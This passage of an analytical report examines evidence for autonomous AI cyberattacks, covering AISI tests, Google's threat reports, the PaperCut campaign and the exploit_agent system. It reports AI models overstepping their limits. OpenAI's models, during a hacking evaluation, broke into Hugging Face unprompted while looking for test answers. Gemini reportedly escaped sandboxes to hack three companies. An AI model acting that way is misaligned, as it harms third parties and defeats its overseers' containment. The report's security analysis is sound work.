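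There is much less evidence on networks whose defences respond during an attack. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes a test in which an automated defender closed ports and changed rules while the attack was under way. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the configuration. A drop is what one would expect, but in at least one configuration attackers still succeeded about half the time against a defender that reacted at machine speed. Alias Robotics develops the software it used and is promoting it for defence, so it has an interest in reporting a large effect.

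Irregular's tests suggest that current models have improved least at avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose meaningful risks to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

That seems to conflict with OpenAI's own rating of the model. One way a model can earn OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber abilities is by being able to devise and carry out a new kind of end-to-end attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. AISI says that Zero Energy supports this rating for both Astra models. The disagreement may be about what counts as hardened. Zero Energy was hardened in its design and configuration, but an organisation that also has people watching its network around the clock would be a harder target.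 AISI has not yet published a test against one.

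## Attacks on real organisations and the human part in them

AISI's ranges had no staff to respond to an attack, but many real organisations have such staff. Since November 2025, investigators have described several attacks on real organisations in which AI did most or all of the work. These cases test the February 2026 Report's third premise, that no complete autonomous attack was on record.

It helps to compare these attacks by who chose the target, who built or configured the system, who approved steps while the attack ran, and what the attack achieved. Whether a human was in the loop depends only on who approved steps. What the attack achieved is often the hardest to learn, because investigators tend to publish more about an attacker's tools than about the victims' losses.

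### The espionage campaign of November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, in which the attackers used Anthropic's model Claude. According to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025), the targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in only a small number of cases. Anthropic mapped the operation over ten days, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went.

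In this campaign, AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at critical decisions. Anthropic's researchers believed it was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out "without substantial human intervention". The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret, though. If an agent runs 5,000 commands and a person makes five decisions, the agent has performed 99.9% of the actions, yet the attack might have failed without the person.

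PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes security critics who doubted the account. One asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time, when everyone else got flattery, stonewalling and "acid trips". That is more a complaint about chatbots than evidence about the campaign. But the main record of who did what was the attackers' use of Claude, which Anthropic could see and outsiders couldn't. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to present its model as powerful, although it probably didn't like announcing that spies were using it. Even if every detail is right, people were still involved in the campaign, so it doesn't refute the third premise.

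### Google's reports of May and September 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks hackers and reports every few months on how they use AI. Its May report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), described the first zero-day exploit that the group believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals were planning to use it against many targets at once. It got past the second login check in a popular administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password.

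The exploit's code had far more explanatory comments than criminals normally write, a textbook layout, and a made-up severity score. From this, Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw, though probably not its own Gemini. The type of flaw is also consistent with AI involvement. A developer had built a mistaken assumption about whom to trust into the program. Such a mistake doesn't cause a crash, so fuzzers tend to miss it, but a model that reads the code can notice that one part contradicts another.

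Google warned the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack. The case therefore supports the first premise, that AI can do single steps of an attack, but it doesn't show whether AI can run a whole one.

The September report described something closer to that. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a group of AI agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. The agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. They also did their own troubleshooting without an operator. In February, Bengio and colleagues had listed failure to recover from simple errors without human help as one of the weaknesses of AI agents.

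But the agents took over only after the attacker had got in, and they followed playbooks the attacker had prepared. In the same report, Google said it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets. A suspected Chinese espionage group had only tried to design a system for the early stages of an intrusion, using Gemini.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, an intruder got into part of the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company didn't yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had switched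 off some safeguards for the test.

No person intended or directed the breach. The models were looking for the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Over a weekend, they reached a limited number of internal data sets and several credentials before Hugging Face detected and stopped them. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and data sets.

The evidence here is unusually good because it comes from both sides of the attack. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, which showed what the intruder did. A victim's log can't easily show whether a person on the attacking side is approving commands, but OpenAI's own investigation supplied that information. OpenAI also brought in outside advisers to check its understanding of what the models had done.

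OpenAI concluded that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. The Report had warned against trusting test results in that setting. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The prototype may explain the difference, or Hugging Face's systems may have been easier to attack than AISI's range.

*Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Geller, 2026) reports similar accidents in which Gemini broke into three companies' systems on separate occasions in 2026. It also reports that Anthropic and Meta had run into the same defects in their test environments.

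### The PaperCut campaign

A campaign that began on 31 August 2026 did have a malicious operator, and it provides the best available numbers on how far agents get in real networks. The security company GreyNoise, which runs decoy systems to study attackers, reported it in *Agents Gone Wild*. The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used AI to develop exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The flaws had become public days earlier. The attacker tried the exploits on a private test network, drew up lists of targets, and then deployed hundreds of agents.

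According to Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, the attacker went from an empty workspace to running code on a real victim's server in under four hours. The campaign spread to 48 countries. GreyNoise's counts show how the numbers fell as the attack went deeper:

| Result | Organisations | Share of those breached |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 395 | 100% |
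| Agents collected credentials | 280 | 71% |
| Agents extracted system or network secrets | 147 | 37% |
| Agents gained full control of the Windows network | 12 | 3% |

At one point the campaign broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. No person could have approved each of those break-ins, but the speed alone is weak evidence about AI, since an ordinary script can also run one exploit against many servers. The later stages are better evidence because every network is different inside. The agents took complete control of 12 networks, in between 5 and 144 minutes each.

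The 3% is a poor measure of the agents' success rate on long attacks. SC Media reports that several days sometimes passed between the first access and full control because the attacker did nothing. Some of the other 383 organisations may have escaped for the same reason, rather than because the agents failed. The delays also suggest that the agents sometimes waited for a person before going further. GreyNoise told SC Media that the great majority of tasks were autonomous, with "a handful of perceived human interruptions". By the strict definition, this campaign occasionally had a human in the loop.

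The agents didn't always do what the attacker wanted either. The attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, but GreyNoise found victims in several of them, including Russia and China. Markovic quotes GreyNoise as unsure whether the attacker aimed to pass the access on to other criminals or use it directly for data theft or ransomware. If the aim was to pass it on, the attack may have been complete once the agents gained access.

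More than half of the victims, 204 organisations, were in education. GreyNoise attributes this to PaperCut's customer base rather than to deliberate targeting. Markovic reports that the United States had the most victims, with 98, followed by the United Kingdom.

### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google reported the kind of system it had not seen in September, in a new *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack that AI ran end to end, with no human in the loop at any stage of the intrusion.

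Google's researchers call the system exploit_agent. It combines several AI agents, which use both leading commercial models and models that run on the attacker's own machines. The agents monitor popular web software. When a developer releases a patch, the agents compare the code before and after, work out which flaw the patch fixes, and write an exploit for it. They then run the exploit, without needing human approval, against systems whose owners haven't installed the patch.

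The researchers found exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. The server also held data from victims, which pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Scripts on the server were for exploring a network from inside, guessing passwords and keeping access to a hacked website. One script removed tools left by rival attackers. The claim that the hackers spoke Russian is based on comments in Russian, and Google didn't name a group or a state.

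Google called the November case a first, although Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) had already called the Hugging Face breach, four months earlier, the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. The two claims are compatible because Google's is about threat actors, people who attack others on purpose. OpenAI's models had no malicious operator in the July breach. In the November case, someone set up a system to break into other people's websites and then let it run.

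Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee made a narrower claim in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), calling it the first example "that we identified". Other investigators may have seen something similar earlier. In July, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an analysis of a campaign whose operator had sent an AI agent a single instruction over the messaging app Telegram. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the agent decided that its first target was probably a dead end, looked for software that more organisations used, and picked a new target itself. Choosing a target this way shows a lot of autonomy, but it doesn't show that the agent could break in.

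With the four questions applied, the main cases look like this:

| Case | Who chose the targets | Who set up the system | Who approved steps during the attack | What the attack achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, November 2025 | The attackers | The attackers | The attackers, at critical decisions | Success at a few of about 30 organisations |
| Credential theft, September 2026 report | The attacker | The attacker, after breaking in | No operator for troubleshooting | Thousands of credentials |
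| Hugging Face, July 2026 | The models | OpenAI, for a test | Nobody | Some internal data and credentials |
| PaperCut, August 2026 | The attacker, though the agents strayed | The attacker | The attacker, occasionally | Access to 395 organisations, full control of 12 |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Probably the operator | The operator | Nobody, according to Google | Data from an undisclosed number of victims |

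### How strong the November evidence is

The biggest uncertainty is how much of the attack chain exploit_agent covered. Otto refers to every stage of the intrusion in his summary, but he quotes Google as saying only that threat actors had managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Vanderlee's description likewise ends when the attacker gains access to an organisation. The server held scripts for the later stages, alongside stolen data, but it isn't clear whether the agents or a person ran those scripts. If a person did, AI carried out the attack without a human in the loop up to the break-in, but not end to end.

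Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that the attacker had built the system to turn a newly released patch into an "attempted break-in" without a person directing each step. The word "attempted" matters because Google gave no number of successful attacks and acknowledged that some AI-made exploits didn't work (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Exploits that don't work seem to be common. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Google found that most didn't work and were probably AI-generated.

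exploit_agent also worked from n-days and not from zero-days. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports Google's view that attackers may find this more efficient than hunting for unknown flaws, because a patch gives a model a limited amount of code to examine. So the case is weak evidence that criminals' agents can find zero-days unaided. It's small comfort to anyone who hasn't updated, though. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's team, told reporters that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed flaws, only "with much greater speed and scale". Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, against an average of eight a month in 2025, but the count doesn't show how many of them AI helped to find.

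Agents that run unsupervised leave a lot of evidence, which Google said makes them easier to detect for now. That agrees with Irregular's finding that newer models had hardly improved at evasion. Whether this protects a victim depends on how quickly somebody reacts. Hugging Face caught its intruder, but the American high school lost its whole network to PaperCut's attacker seven minutes after the first access.

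In the November attack, somebody still had to build or install exploit_agent, pay for or steal access to the models, and decide to use the agent against other people's websites. One of the Russian comments is an instruction to enter the models' access keys in the configuration file, "not in the chat". This does not amount to having a human in the loop, but the attack did depend on a person's decision to launch it, unlike the Hugging Face breach.

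The account of exploit_agent comes only from Google, which is also developing AI security tools and so benefits from alarm about AI attacks. GreyNoise's findings make the account more believable, because it separately found that agents had carried out most of a different campaign. Chance played a large part in both discoveries, since Google came across an exposed server and another security firm, Blackpoint, found the PaperCut attacker's tools in an exposed directory. The public record therefore probably over-represents careless attackers. An attacker who secured the server would leave investigators little besides the victims' logs, and Hugging Face could not tell from its logs which model had attacked it.
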